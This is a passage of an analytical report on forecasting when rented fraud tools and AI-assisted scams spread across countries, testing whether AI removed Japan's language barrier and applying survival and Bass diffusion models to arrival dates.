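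A seller can list a country as supported even if no one there is attacked. YY Lai Yu supports 119 countries but concentrates on Japan. The security company Resecurity got into Iron Man's systems and found 2,360 templates for organisations in 130 countries, but the kits in Microsoft's case had mostly hit the United States and Japan. A forecaster who dated a tool's arrival by its templates would conclude that Iron Man had reached perhaps a hundred countries where it had hardly attacked anyone.

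Evidence of an attack is better, but it depends on how investigators look for attacks. Silent Push put a country on its list of 121 only if a Smishing Triad web address mentioned the country by name. Hungary is on the list, although none of the dozens of postal and delivery companies that Silent Push names is Hungarian. Iceland and Algeria are not on it, although the group imitated both of their post offices. So the list can omit a country with better evidence of an attack than one it includes.

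Visits to a fake page show that messages arrived and that some people believed them. Silent Push obtained server logs covering part of the Smishing Triad's systems and counted over a million page visits in 20 days. Some visitors may have been researchers or automated scanners, and most people who open such a page leave without entering anything. NRK's data on Magic Cat, reported in heise online's *Phishing network around "Darcula" exposed for scam text messages*, show 13 million clicks and 884,000 people who entered card details, or about one person for every 15 clicks.

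Counts of victims vary widely. Google's *A dual strategy* put Lighthouse's victims at over a million in more than 120 countries. These figures are close to Silent Push's million page visits and 121 countries. That may be a coincidence, but if Google's figures come from similar data, some of its "victims" may only have opened a page. For Outsider, Google's *How we're combatting AI scams with security, legislation and more* gives hundreds of thousands of victims and losses "in the millions". The FBI's figures for the same operation are at least 3.87 million stolen cards and $1.9 billion in losses, according to *Google подав до суду на китайську кіберзлочинну організацію*, a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026). The FBI counted from July 2023 and may have estimated losses from the number of cards, at about $490 each.

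These totals don't show whether Hungarians have lost money. The bank in Budapest is better placed to find out than Google or the FBI, because it knows which of its customers' cards someone has added to an unfamiliar phone. It could search its records back to 2023 for clusters of such cases and ask the affected customers whether they had received a text about a parcel. The date of the first cluster would be a better arrival date than any in the table above.

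### Older and simpler spreads

To judge whether the kits spread unusually fast, a forecaster needs cases in which generative AI wasn't the reason a crime crossed a border.

The closest match is Classiscam, a rented scam kit whose customers use automated Telegram accounts to make fake pages for online marketplaces and delivery companies. From the first half of 2021 to the first half of 2023, these pages imitated 251 brands in 79 countries, according to a Group-IB study that WorkSmart Asia (2023) reposted. Customers edited the templates' language and currency. Most of that period came before ChatGPT's release, so a rented kit could cover dozens of countries with ordinary translation.

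Fraud using contactless cards spread more slowly. In a relay attack, malware on the victim's phone passes the card's signal to a criminal's phone, which can use it at a distant cash machine. By March 2024 criminals had used such malware, built on a research tool from a German university, against customers of three Czech banks. The Slovak security company ESET published the first account of it that August, and the Russian company F6 dates the first cases in Russia to the same month. In April 2025 the Italian company Cleafy described attacks in Italy with SuperCard X, a relay service from Chinese-speaking sellers. In August 2025 the Dutch company ThreatFabric described PhantomCard, which a local seller had adapted for Brazil from another Chinese service.

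The method took about 5 months to spread from Czechia to Russia, 13 to Italy and 17 to Brazil. Different gangs used different software, so these lags are for the method rather than for a single tool. One tool, SuperCard X, spread from Italy to Russia in about a month, if F6 is right that Russians first encountered it in May 2025. This fits the idea that a method spreads faster once someone sells it as a service, though one case is weak evidence.

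Brazilian banking trojans, malicious programs that wait for the victim to log in to a bank, took a year or more to reach Spain. ESET found that one of them, Grandoreiro, had been active in Brazil since at least 2017 and expanded to Spain in 2019. Because only the years are known, the lag could be anywhere from 12 to 36 months. Kaspersky dates Grandoreiro to 2016, which would raise the maximum to 48 months. Portuguese speakers can learn to write passable Spanish quickly, so language is unlikely to explain the whole delay. The gangs also needed fake windows that imitated each Spanish bank and people to launder the money. In July 2021, Spanish police arrested 16 people on suspicion of laundering money stolen with Grandoreiro and a similar trojan.

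Hiring was probably the slowest part of investment-romance fraud, in which a scammer courts the victim for weeks before suggesting a fake investment. Chinese police and newspapers were describing the crime by 2019. In September 2021 the FBI warned Americans of a new trend in romance scams involving cryptocurrency, after reported losses to romance scams that year had reached $133 million by July. In May 2021 the British company Sophos described fake trading apps aimed at people in Asia, and in October it described American and European victims of the same kind of app. Its reports are only five months apart, but the fraud had taken at least a year to move from Chinese-speaking to English-speaking victims, unless earlier American cases went unrecognised.

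The earliest dated market for the text-message kits is the United States. Google's complaint cites 32,094 fake US Postal Service websites from July 2023 to October 2024, according to Michigan Public (2025). By October 2023, what looks like the same campaign was also imitating the postal services of 12 other countries, from Costa Rica to Finland, according to an article cited by Silent Push.

| Tool or method | Earlier market | Later market | Lag in months | Main weakness |
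|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake postal sites | United States, July 2023 | 12 other countries, by October 2023 | about 3 | the first date may only be when counting began |
| SuperCard X | Italy, by April 2025 | Russia, May 2025 | about 1 | the Italian date is a report |
| Relay fraud | Czechia, by March 2024 | Russia, August 2024 | about 5 | different gangs and software |
| Relay fraud | Czechia, by March 2024 | Italy, by April 2025 | about 13 | the Italian date is a report |
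| Relay fraud | Czechia, by March 2024 | Brazil, by August 2025 | about 17 | the Brazilian date is a report |
| Grandoreiro | Brazil, 2017 | Spain, 2019 | 12 to 36 | only the years are known |
| Investment-romance fraud | China, by 2019 | United States, by early 2021 | roughly 12 to 30 | both dates may be too late |

The lags were short for crimes whose tools a customer could rent and use with little local preparation, and long for crimes that needed fluent staff or a new laundering network. This pattern is a reasonable starting point for forecasting fraud with cloned Hungarian voices. The software may arrive in a month, but a gang would still have to find people to receive the money and learn how Hungarian banks check transfers. The table has only seven rows, three of which share a starting date, so an average lag would not be reliable.

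### How first-seen dates go wrong

A report can appear years after a tool's first use. Group-IB's count of Outsider's pages begins in December 2025, but the FBI traces the platform's thefts back to July 2023, 29 months earlier. The name Lighthouse first appeared in the press in January 2025, 18 months after the first fake postal sites in Google's complaint. Investigators may also wait a long time before publishing what they know about a tool. NRK (2026) received its tip about Magic Cat early in 2024 and pursued the developer and other scammers for more than a year.

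Late reporting can make a lag look too short as well as too long. If a forecaster dates the Czech cases by ESET's report, relay fraud seems to have reached Russia in the same month that it appeared in Czechia, although the crimes began five months apart. When a company first recognises a kit, it may search the whole internet and find that the kit has reached dozens of countries, all in one week, as Silent Push did. The kit then seems to have reached those countries together in April 2025, but it could have reached each of them at any time since the summer of 2023. Because these dates are censored, a forecaster should record the interval for each country instead of the month of the report.

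Each security company also sees only some of the world's attacks. In Microsoft's case, more than three-quarters of the messages went to Microsoft customers, perhaps because those are the messages Microsoft can see. Silent Push found that two Chinese companies, Tencent and Alibaba, hosted over half of the Smishing Triad's sites. But Unit 42, which found 194,000 of the network's domains, concluded that the sites were mainly on American cloud services. Both may be right about the sites they detected. Crime tools will tend to be recorded as arriving late, or not at all, in countries where no large security company has customers.

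The spread of phishing kits is harder to date when the kits hide their fake pages from outsiders. Lucid, for example, shows its fake page only to phones that connect from the chosen country, and everyone else sees an imitation shoe shop. A researcher in London who opens a link meant for Hungarians may therefore conclude that it is harmless. A bank can reduce this problem by asking customers to forward suspicious texts and opening the links safely from inside Hungary.

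Renaming a tool makes its spread harder to date. If Magic Mouse counts as a new tool, it seems to have reached much of the world within weeks, which lowers the average lag. But it hasn't spread at all if it counts as Magic Cat under another name, because the same customers changed software. The second reading is usually better for measuring a protective gap, since victims are affected by when the capability arrived. Treating an umbrella name as one tool causes the opposite error. Silent Push attributes every site built with these kits to the Smishing Triad because it can't tell the buyers apart, so an apparent spread from Australia to Peru may be two unrelated gangs with the same supplier. Tools also don't always spread from rich English-speaking countries. Group-IB describes a text-message operation that has operated mainly in Latin America since the second half of 2025 and has expanded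 to 72 countries.

The most serious gap in the record is the crimes that never spread. Security companies write about a Brazilian trojan when it turns up in Spain, but seldom about one that stays in Brazil. Suppose that ten trojans succeed in Brazil, four reach Spain after an average of 18 months, and six never leave. The next one would have a 60 per cent chance of never reaching Spain, but a Spanish bank that saw only the published lags might expect it in 18 months. A table of arrivals would also omit countries where no arrival has been recorded. Silent Push, for example, found no firm evidence that the Smishing Triad persistently targets Russia, and it also treats Iran and North Korea as exceptions.

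Unused templates are the closest thing to a record of crime tools failing to spread. Iron Man's makers thought 130 countries were worth including. If Resecurity or Microsoft published when each template was made and when, if ever, a customer first used it, forecasters could count the countries where the software was ready but the crime did not follow.

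## Testing whether AI has removed a language barrier

In Japan the software was ready and the crime followed on a huge scale. The usual explanation is that criminals abroad couldn't write natural Japanese until AI chatbots did it for them. If that is true, a forecaster should expect a similar wave in every other language that models now write as well as Japanese. But if the wave came from a new kit or from badly protected accounts, progress in language models is a poor way to predict who will be targeted next. In that case, the bank in Budapest should watch for new kits and check how well its own logins are protected.

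### Japan's wave of phishing

In The Record's *Japan orgs targeted by CoGUI phishing kit impersonating Amazon, Rakuten*, Ryan Kalember, chief strategy officer of the email security company Proofpoint, blames AI for the loss of Japan's language barrier. "That barrier that Japan used to have is no longer," he said. According to Kalember, phishing in Japanese was rare for years because criminals didn't know the language or the etiquette, and ChatGPT now supplies both.

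The best-known numbers also come from Proofpoint. According to The Star's *Over 80 per cent of scam emails globally targeted Japan in May* (2025), the company counted a record 770 million scam emails worldwide in May 2025, and 81.4 per cent of those it analysed targeted Japanese speakers. The monthly worldwide total was 100 to 200 million before 2025 and passed 500 million that year.

The 81.4 per cent covers only the 240 million emails with usable sender data, about 195 million of which targeted Japanese speakers. Nobody knows whom the other 530 million targeted, so the share of all the emails that targeted Japanese speakers could be anywhere from 25 to 94 per cent. Proofpoint says it analyses around a quarter of the world's email, but the figures still come from a single company, which sells protection against the threat it describes.

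Japan has independent figures. The Council of Anti-Phishing Japan, an association of companies and public bodies, has collected reports of phishing since 2005. The chair of its steering committee, 加藤 (2026), in *フィッシング詐欺の現状と対策*, sets the yearly totals beside the losses from bank and card fraud:

| Year | Phishing reports | Growth on the year before | Illicit bank transfers (¥ billion) | Card fraud (¥ billion) |
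|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 55,787 | | 2.5 | 27.4 |
| 2020 | 224,676 | × 4.0 | 1.1 | 25.3 |
| 2021 | 526,504 | × 2.3 | 0.8 | 33.0 |
| 2022 | 968,832 | × 1.8 | 1.5 | 43.7 |
| 2023 | 1,196,390 | × 1.2 | 8.7 | 54.1 |
| 2024 | 1,718,036 | × 1.4 | 8.7 | 55.5 |
| 2025 | 2,454,297 | × 1.4 | 10.4 | 51.1 |

Reports grew 17-fold in the three years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and about 2.5-fold in the three years after. In 2025, reports to the council rose by 43 per cent, much less than Proofpoint's monthly volume, which more than doubled. The two sources count different things, since a filter can block an email before anyone sees and reports it.

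Proofpoint's own timeline also dates the sharp rise in scam emails to around February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT came out and so too early for ChatGPT to have started it. Proofpoint's *CoGUI Phish Kit Targets Japan with Millions of Messages* adds that high-volume phishing in Japan is not new, citing similar campaigns that the company described in 2020. This is hard to reconcile with Kalember's account that criminals had left Japan alone.

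AI could have contributed to the rise even though it began before ChatGPT, because machine translation had already removed Iceland's language barrier by 2019. ChatGPT may also have sped up the rise, but how much it added depends on how fast reports would have grown without it. At the 2022 growth rate, there would have been about 6 million reports in 2025, far more than there were. At the slower 2023 rate, there would have been about 1.8 million, some 630,000 fewer than there were, and AI and other new factors would together account for the difference. The 2023 rate is a doubtful baseline, however, because that was ChatGPT's first full year and the rate may already include some of its effect.

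The bank losses are better evidence of an effect from AI. They rose nearly sixfold in 2023 while phishing reports rose by less than a quarter, so the average fake message seems to have become more profitable. More convincing Japanese could explain this, but so could real-time phishing, in which criminals use the victim's one-time code before it expires. 加藤 names this method as a cause of the growing losses, and Japanese police date its spread to around 2019. Losses stayed level in 2024, although language models improved a great deal that year. Card fraud fell in 2025 while phishing reports reached a record, so the number of messages is a poor measure of harm.

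### Rival explanations for the wave

Much of the phishing in 2025 used CoGUI, a kit in circulation since at least October 2024. Like Lucid, it uses location, browser language and device to show its fake pages only to intended victims. Its users sent more than 172 million messages in January 2025, most of them in campaigns that imitated Amazon. Proofpoint thinks that several groups use the kit and that they are probably Chinese speakers, partly because its settings contain Chinese labels. CoGUI's users concentrate on Japan, whereas Darcula's attack much of the world. Even the few CoGUI campaigns in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States mainly targeted Japanese speakers and companies with staff in Japan. The jump in early 2025 fits the appearance of this kit in late 2024 much better than it fits the release of a chatbot in 2022.

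The volume of these emails fell sharply around the Lunar New Year, in late January and early February, which supports the view that the senders were Chinese. It also suggests that people's working hours limited the volume, because a fully automated system could have kept sending through the holiday. We can't tell from the drop whether a person or a model wrote the text. Yukimi Sota of Proofpoint Japan, who told reporters that AI had broken the language barrier, also raised the possibility of an attack led by a foreign government, which would be a different explanation for the number of emails.

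A year later, in February 2026, reports to the council again dropped sharply, after the disruption of botnets and residential proxies, which are hijacked home devices that pass on criminals' traffic. Mail from China that had apparently travelled through such devices fell from 69.7 per cent of the total to 5.2 per cent. Models wrote Japanese as well in February as they had in January, so the volume must have depended on cheap delivery. Whether it also depended on AI is unknown, because AI remained available throughout.

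Criminals had also found a new target in Japanese online brokerage accounts. Brokers had tightened their checks on withdrawals, but a customer's password was often enough to buy and sell shares. The criminals bought a thinly traded stock, broke into other people's accounts, sold the shares they found there and used the money to buy the same stock, which pushed up its price. Then they sold their own shares at a profit. The scheme avoided the withdrawal checks because no money had to leave the victims' accounts by bank transfer.

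警察庁's *令和７年におけるサイバー空間をめぐる脅威の情勢等について* (2026), the annual cybercrime report of Japan's National Police Agency, records 17,668 break-ins and 9,824 unauthorised trades in 2025. The criminals bought and sold about ¥740.8 billion of shares, which is not the amount the victims lost. The council received 316,414 reports of emails that imitated brokers, nearly all from March onwards. If there were hardly any such emails in 2024, they account for about 43 per cent of the year's growth in phishing reports. Better Japanese doesn't explain why criminals turned to brokers that spring. Proofpoint saw more finance-themed CoGUI campaigns in April but could not confirm that the kit was used in the thefts.

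加藤 describes precedents in which criminals used stolen passwords to redirect loans from a life insurer in 2021 and to spend other people's money through a payment app in 2022. On this evidence, a forecaster in another country could learn more from a list of services that let people move assets with only a password than from a benchmark of the local language.

Weak email authentication helped the messages arrive. Through a standard called DMARC, the owner of a domain can tell mail services to deliver, quarantine or reject messages that fail a check on the sender. Sjouwerman (2024) wrote in *Unmasking the Threat* that major Japanese companies were slower to adopt DMARC than those in the Philippines and Thailand. This weakness was not new, so it can't by itself explain the rise, but from about May 2024 criminals sent far more mail in the name of companies whose setting was to deliver messages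 that failed the check, including companies unrelated to the brand in the message. Sjouwerman, writing for the security company KnowBe4 eighteen months after ChatGPT's release, also blamed Japan's wealth and its respect for deadlines, and did not mention AI.

### What AI can explain in Japan

Kalember's example of what ChatGPT can do is a fraudulent letter from a Japanese supplier asking a school district to change its payment details. The writer has to find the right degree of politeness for a stranger, and a mistake could reveal the fraud. A fake Amazon notice is much easier to write. Criminals can copy a real one, or pay a fluent speaker to write a single text that they send to millions of people. The council's examples include phishing emails that reuse the same wording and change only the brand. AI is therefore a plausible explanation for tailored letters and conversations in Japanese,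 but a weak one for the mass mailings that make up Proofpoint's numbers.

Police have direct evidence of AI translation in one case. In May 2025 Indian investigators arrested six people over support scams, in which a false virus warning persuades someone to phone a "helpdesk" and pay for repairs. According to Japan's National Police Agency, which worked with the investigators, the group had used generative AI to pick its targets, make the warnings and translate into Japanese. The software may well have replaced a Japanese speaker. Yet Japan recorded 1,066 support scams in 2025, 30 per cent fewer than in 2024, while losses rose by 40 per cent to about ¥1.4 billion. If AI was helping foreign gangs enter this market, they were taking larger sums from fewer people.

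Other gangs still use people to talk to victims. From autumn 2024, criminals phoned Japanese companies, posing as their banks, and directed employees to a fake login page. Many of the calls began with a recorded voice and then switched to a human one. Police saw no losses from these calls between May and October 2025, then a new surge in November. The six-month gap looks more like a gang losing its staff or changing its plans than a change in what software can do. Japanese police also know of people who went abroad at the invitation of someone they had met online and ended up working in phone scams, so Japanese-speaking labour is available outside Japan.

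The newest official figures don't settle whether AI has removed a language barrier, because they combine frauds that used AI with frauds that didn't. MLex's *Japan ransomware cases, internet-enabled fraud losses hit records* (2026) reports that losses from internet-enabled fraud reached ¥176 billion in the first half of 2026, 45 per cent more than a year earlier, even though phishing reports had collapsed in February. In 2025 about six in ten internet frauds involved calling or messaging apps, where a criminal has to keep up a conversation and AI could help a great deal.

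### Southern Africa: a barrier that may still hold

Anna Collard, the KnowBe4 adviser on whom Gibson relies, made the opposite claim about southern Africa in October 2026. Collard argued that remote scammers still struggle to speak isiZulu or Tshivenda, but that this protection weakens every year and "buys time rather than safety".

However, scammers may not need these languages. Only 8.7 per cent of South Africans speak mainly English at home, compared with about 24 per cent who speak isiZulu. But banks, employers and government offices use English, so a customer who speaks isiZulu at home expects the bank to write in English. A criminal targeting South Africans therefore loses little by not being able to write isiZulu, whereas one who can't write Japanese can't reach most people in Japan.

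If isiZulu scams are rare because models are bad at isiZulu, they should become common as the models improve. But they may never become common if criminals can already reach enough isiZulu speakers in English, and in that case the language barrier has not protected those who read English for years. Counting isiZulu scams can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could instead study people who read little English, such as some older people in rural areas. If these people have money that a remote criminal could reach, but criminals rarely cheat them in any language, the barrier is probably real.

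There is little independent evidence. AfroBench confirms that models do worse in African languages, but there seems to be no published test of whether isiZulu or Tshivenda speakers can recognise an AI-written scam. Kerissa Varma, Microsoft's chief security adviser for Africa, said in October 2025 that attackers were already using AI to fit phishing messages to local languages and cultures. Microsoft, which like KnowBe4 sells security products, also reports that 54 per cent of people click on AI-enhanced phishing, about four and a half times the usual rate. That figure doesn't separate isiZulu from English, so it can't show whether Varma or Collard is right. They may both be right, since Varma was talking about written messages and Collard's hardest test is a phone call.

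Scam centres can hire local speakers, and INTERPOL found such centres in 72 per cent of the African countries that answered its survey, with the highest concentration in Southern and West Africa. The survey asked police forces how present scam centres were in their country. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of countries:

| Answer | Countries out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Extremely present | 3 |
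| Very present | 6 |
| Moderately present | 12 |
| Slightly present | 5 |
| Not present at all | 6 |
| No information | 4 |

The 72 per cent includes the five countries that answered "slightly". Without them, the figure falls to 58 per cent. The answers are impressions rather than counts, and 13 of the 49 countries INTERPOL approached did not reply.

A scam centre also doesn't have to target people nearby. Criminals in South Africa who take over or imitate business email accounts mainly attack companies in the United States, according to Microsoft data that INTERPOL cites. A centre in Johannesburg could employ dozens of isiZulu speakers and have them work entirely in English. The survey makes it likely that criminals in the region could get past the language barrier by hiring, but it isn't evidence that they have.

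The same survey produced a misleading figure about AI. INTERPOL (2026) stated in a press release that AI is enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes in Africa. That figure is the sum of the 47 per cent of respondents who answered "occasionally" and the 8 per cent who answered "frequently". The other choices were "rarely", "never" and "not sure". The 55 per cent therefore appears to be the share of police forces that see AI at least occasionally, or about 20 of the 36. If those forces saw AI in one case out of 50, the others never saw it, and all the countries had equal caseloads, AI would be involved in about 1 per cent of crimes. Anyone who used the press release to estimate AI's effect on African languages might therefore start from a number dozens of times too high.

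### A checklist for attribution

Five checks can help a forecaster decide whether AI removed a language barrier.

1. Timing. Find the date when criminals could first use a model that was good enough in the language, and compare it with the date when the crime began to rise. The crime figures should go back several years before the model, because a steep rise looks like the model's work if the graph starts on its release date. A delay of some months after the release still fits, since gangs need time to adopt a tool.

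2. Dose. If AI is the cause, gangs that use it more should do better in the language than gangs that use it less. Seized computers and chat logs can show who used it and for what. The most informative moment is when a gang loses access to AI and keeps everything else. After the court order that barred the Outsider group from Gemini, for example, investigators could have compared the group's earnings in languages its members speak with its earnings in languages they don't. In practice the FBI had seized the group's servers at about the same time, which would spoil the comparison.

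3. Comparison languages. AI has improved in dozens of languages at once, so a surge in only one of them needs an additional cause. Japan has about 1.5 per cent of the world's people and received at least a quarter of Proofpoint's scam emails. Criminals might simply have started with the richest market that AI opened to them, but then South Korea should have had a wave of its own soon afterwards.

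The comparison works best when a tool supports one language but not a similar one. Suppose new voice software supports isiZulu but not Tshivenda, and a South African bank records successful scam calls per 100,000 customers in the year before and the year after the software's release. In this invented example, the rate rises from 40 to 60 in English, from 4 to 6 in Tshivenda and from 4 to 16 in isiZulu. The English and Tshivenda rates both rose by half, so the bank would have expected a rate of 6 in isiZulu, and the actual rate is 10 higher. A scam centre that had just hired isiZulu speakers would produce the same numbers, so the bank also needs recordings to find out whether the voices were synthetic.

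4. Text quality. Collect scam messages from before and after the model's release, mix them with genuine ones, remove the dates and ask native speakers which look suspicious. If the old messages were already fluent, there was little barrier left for AI to remove. If the new ones are much better, something has changed, but it may be a hired writer or a text copied from a real company. The Japanese council's archive would make this test possible for every year of the rise.

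5. Rival explanations. List what else changed in the same months: kits, delivery methods, poorly protected services, rules on moving money, hired speakers and the way people report crimes. Then look for something that one explanation predicts and another doesn't. A wave caused by better Japanese should have reached banks, shops and brokers together, whereas a wave caused by a flaw in brokers' logins should have hit brokers hardest and faded as they fixed it. Reports of fake broker emails reached about 74,000 in May 2025 and fell to roughly 11,000 by December, which favours the flaw.

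More than one explanation will often remain plausible after the checks, and the forecast should then include them all. Suppose the bank in Budapest gives a 25 per cent chance that AI was the main cause of Japan's wave and a 75 per cent chance that kits and weak logins were. It thinks a similar wave in Hungarian within two years has a 60 per cent chance if AI was the main cause and a 20 per cent chance if kits and weak logins were. Its forecast is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2, or 30 per cent. If it had accepted Kalember's explanation without testing it, its forecast would have been 60 per cent.

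## Turning dated arrivals into a probability forecast

The 60 and 20 per cent in the bank's forecast were guesses. A table of past arrivals is a better starting point, provided it also lists the markets that criminals haven't reached yet.

In this invented example, a rented tool for making scam calls in cloned voices first worked in Britain, and the bank has since tracked it in eight other markets. Criminals began using it in six of them after 2, 3, 5, 6, 9 and 14 months. They had not used it in the other two by 18 months, when the bank makes its forecast.

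### A constant rate of arrival

The simplest model assumes a constant hazard. The hazard is the chance that an event happens in the next short period, given that it has not happened yet. To estimate it:

1. Add up the months that each market spent untouched. The six that criminals reached contribute 2 + 3 + 5 + 6 + 9 + 14 = 39 months and the other two contribute 36, which makes 75 market-months.
2. Divide the number of arrivals by the total: 6 / 75 = 0.08 a month.
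3. Calculate the chance of arrival within t months as 1 − e^(−0.08t).

The chance of arrival is 21 per cent within 3 months, 38 per cent within 6 and 62 per cent within 12. The median lag is ln 2 / 0.08, or 8.7 months, and the mean is 1 / 0.08, or 12.5 months.

Averaging only the six observed lags gives 6.5 months, about half the model's mean. Treating the two censored markets as if criminals had arrived at month 18 raises the average to 9.4 months, which is still too short. The model avoids both errors by including the 36 months those markets went without an arrival and counting no arrival for either.

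Under a constant hazard, a market that has gone 18 months without an attack is as likely to have its first one in the next year as a market that the tool's users became able to attack yesterday. In the invented data, however, the hazard appears to fall over time. There were 4 arrivals in the first 40 market-months (0.10 per market-month), all within six months of the start, and 2 in the remaining 35 (0.057 per market-month). Six arrivals are too few to distinguish a falling hazard from chance, but a real decline could mean that criminals attacked the easier markets first or that some markets are permanently out of their reach.

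Suppose a quarter of markets are out of reach and the rest have a rate of 6/39, or 0.154 a month. A new market then has a 63 per cent chance of an arrival within a year, almost the same as before. But a market untouched for 18 months is probably out of reach, so its chance is only 13 per cent, compared with 62 per cent under the constant hazard. If Hungary is one of the two untouched markets, the bank's forecast depends almost entirely on which model it uses, and eight lags are too few to show which is right. The bank needs other evidence, such as whether gangs already have people in Hungary who can receive stolen money.

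### Uncertain and late dates

Many arrival dates are less exact than these. A forecaster can still use them by looking for the rate, λ, that makes the whole table most probable. Each market contributes one factor:

| What the forecaster knows | Factor |
|---|---|
| Criminals arrived at month t | λe^(−λt) |
| They had not arrived by month c | e^(−λc) |
| They arrived between months a and b | e^(−λa) − e^(−λb) |

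The best estimate is the λ that gives the largest product. When the table has only exact dates and markets with no arrival yet, this estimate equals the number of arrivals divided by the total number of market-months.

If the 14-month date comes from a security company's first report, the attacks could have started at any time before it. The factor for that market then becomes 1 − e^(−14λ), the best rate rises from 0.080 to 0.090, and the chance of arrival within a year rises from 62 to 66 per cent. One vague date therefore changes the forecast only slightly, but every date in a table built from Silent Push's list of 121 countries would be vague.

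Late reporting biases first-seen dates, and it also affects the markets that seem untouched. If arrivals take four months to appear in the records, the bank knows only that its two quiet markets were untouched at month 14, so the total falls to 67 market-months and the rate rises to 0.090. At that rate, there is a 30 per cent chance that criminals have reached a given quiet market in the last four months without the bank knowing.

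Reporting delays vary in practice. The forecaster can estimate them from cases where the dates of both the first attack and the first report are known, then give recent months with no reported arrival only partial weight. If 60 per cent of arrivals appear in the records within three months, a month with no reported arrival three months ago counts as 0.6 of a month without an arrival.

### When one arrival leads to the next

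With a known constant hazard, news that the tool has reached Slovakia doesn't change the forecast for Hungary. In practice gangs copy what works elsewhere. Bass built a model of this kind of imitation for consumer goods in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested it on eleven products. It assumes that the timing of a person's first purchase depends on how many people have already bought the product. For crime tools, markets take the place of buyers, and the hazard is

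p + qF(t),

where F(t) is the share of markets already reached, p stands for independent adoption and q for imitation. If q is zero, the hazard is constant. If p is zero, F follows the logistic curve. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, give the solution:

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

The number of new arrivals per month peaks at t = ln(q/p) / (p + q). With p = 0.02 and q = 0.4 a month, the peak comes after ln(20) / 0.42, or about 7.1 months. The hazard starts at 0.02 a month and has risen to 0.22 by the time criminals have reached half the markets. For a market chosen at the start, the two models give these chances of arrival:

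| Within | Constant hazard of 0.08 | Bass model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 21% | 11% |
| 6 months | 38% | 35% |
| 12 months | 62% | 88% |

A market that has had no arrival by month 6 has a 49 per cent chance of one in the next three months, over four times its chance in the first three months. The bank should therefore grow more worried the longer it goes unaffected while others are hit.

The basic Bass model leaves out geography, so an attack in Peru raises Hungary's hazard as much as one in Slovakia. A shared cause can also look like imitation when the model is fitted. If a seller adds templates for 50 countries in one update, arrivals will cluster and the fitted imitation coefficient, q, will be high, even though no gang copied another. The model will then predict further rapid spread when the burst may already be over.

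Fits made before the peak have a worse problem, because the early data contain almost no information about the ceiling. A ceiling slows the spread noticeably only once criminals have reached a good share of the markets they will eventually reach. Suppose two spreads have the same q of 0.4, but one has a p of 0.02 and will eventually reach 100 countries, while the other has a p of 0.01 and will reach 200. After three months each has reached about 11 countries, but after a year the totals are 88 and 154.

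Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020) proved in *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* that learning the final number of adopters, N, takes at least about N^(2/3) observed adoptions. When imitation drives the spread, that many adoptions don't accumulate until at least two-thirds of the way to the peak. For 100 countries, N^(2/3) is about 22, which the smaller of the two invented spreads reaches after 4.6 of its 7.1 months. This is only a rough guide, because the proof concerns very large populations. The rate of imitation is much easier to learn.

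Baek and colleagues point out that forecasters can get around the limit if they have outside information about N. Someone forecasting the number of countries reached knows there are only about 200, but someone forecasting the number of victims or gangs has no such information.

Early fits also tend to err in a dangerous direction, suggesting that a crime tool has almost finished spreading when it hasn't. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, found that the estimated ceiling is often close to the number of adopters in the latest data. In simulations resembling marketing problems, a standard fitting method could put the ceiling 20 per cent too low and q 30 per cent too high. Making the model more flexible didn't help. In six real cases, it made the estimates drift more as new data came in. *The Impact of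 Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* adds that the drift can go the opposite way when the curve is skewed differently, so a forecaster can't simply raise every early ceiling by a fifth.

Borrowing p and q from older products isn't safe either. The lecture notes *Product Adoption and Diffusion* give averages of 0.001 for p and 0.51 for q in developed countries. These are normally yearly rates, which puts the peak about 12 years after launch, but relay fraud took only 5 to 17 months to get from Czechia to Russia, Italy and Brazil.

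The bank should use the constant hazard for its main forecast until the number of new markets reached each month has clearly started to fall. It can run the Bass model with several ceilings to see how much worse things could get.

### Differences between markets and tools

Hungary differs from the average market, and a forecaster can allow for this with covariates, which are measured characteristics that raise or lower the hazard. The usual form is

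λ = λ₀e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂),

so each covariate multiplies the base rate, λ₀. In an invented case, the base rate is 0.05 a month. It triples where open-weight software speaks the language well and halves where banks delay payments to new accounts. A market with good software and no delays has a rate of 0.15 and an 83 per cent chance of an arrival within a year. Delaying payments lowers the chance to 59 per cent.

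The Bass model can also include covariates. Langrené and colleagues describe one version in which p and q depend on each country's characteristics, and another that multiplies the whole hazard by a factor that changes over time, such as price. For a crime tool, that factor could reflect its weekly rent or the month when police seized its servers. The language covariate should also change over time, since a language model that wrote poor Hungarian in 2024 may have a successor that writes it well.

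Six arrivals can't support even these two covariates. A common rule of thumb is about ten events per covariate, and correlated covariates are harder still to separate. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) shows how large this problem can be. In 2025, 9.9 per cent of working-age people used AI in countries whose main language is low-resource, compared with 21.3 per cent elsewhere. Adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age shrank the gap from 11.4 points to 2.1, and two of the four statistical methods gave intervals that just included zero. A forecaster who included language but not income in a model of crime would probably be measuring mostly wealth.

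The country classifications add to the doubt. Misra and colleagues give each country one dominant language. They count Chad and Eswatini as high-resource, presumably because of French and English, although many people there would rather speak another language.

Most tools have too few arrivals for a reliable rate of their own. Treating every tool separately gives wild estimates, while lumping them all together hides real differences. Partial pooling is a compromise: each tool's estimate moves towards the average of similar tools, and it moves further when the tool has less data. If past tools suggest a rate of 0.08 and the forecaster gives that experience the weight of 50 market-months, it counts as 4 arrivals in 50 months. The pooled rate is

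(4 + new arrivals) / (50 + new market-months).

| Data on the new tool (invented) | Its own rate | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 arrivals in 25 market-months | 0 | 0.053 |
| 1 arrival in 5 market-months | 0.20 | 0.091 |
| 10 arrivals in 50 market-months | 0.20 | 0.14 |

Without pooling, the forecast for the tool in the top row would stay at zero forever. The more past tools differed from each other, the less weight their average should get in the forecast for a new one. Rented phishing kits and Brazilian banking trojans belong in separate groups, since a trojan needs fake windows for each foreign bank. A renamed kit such as Magic Mouse should count as more data on Magic Cat.

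### Simulating the forecast

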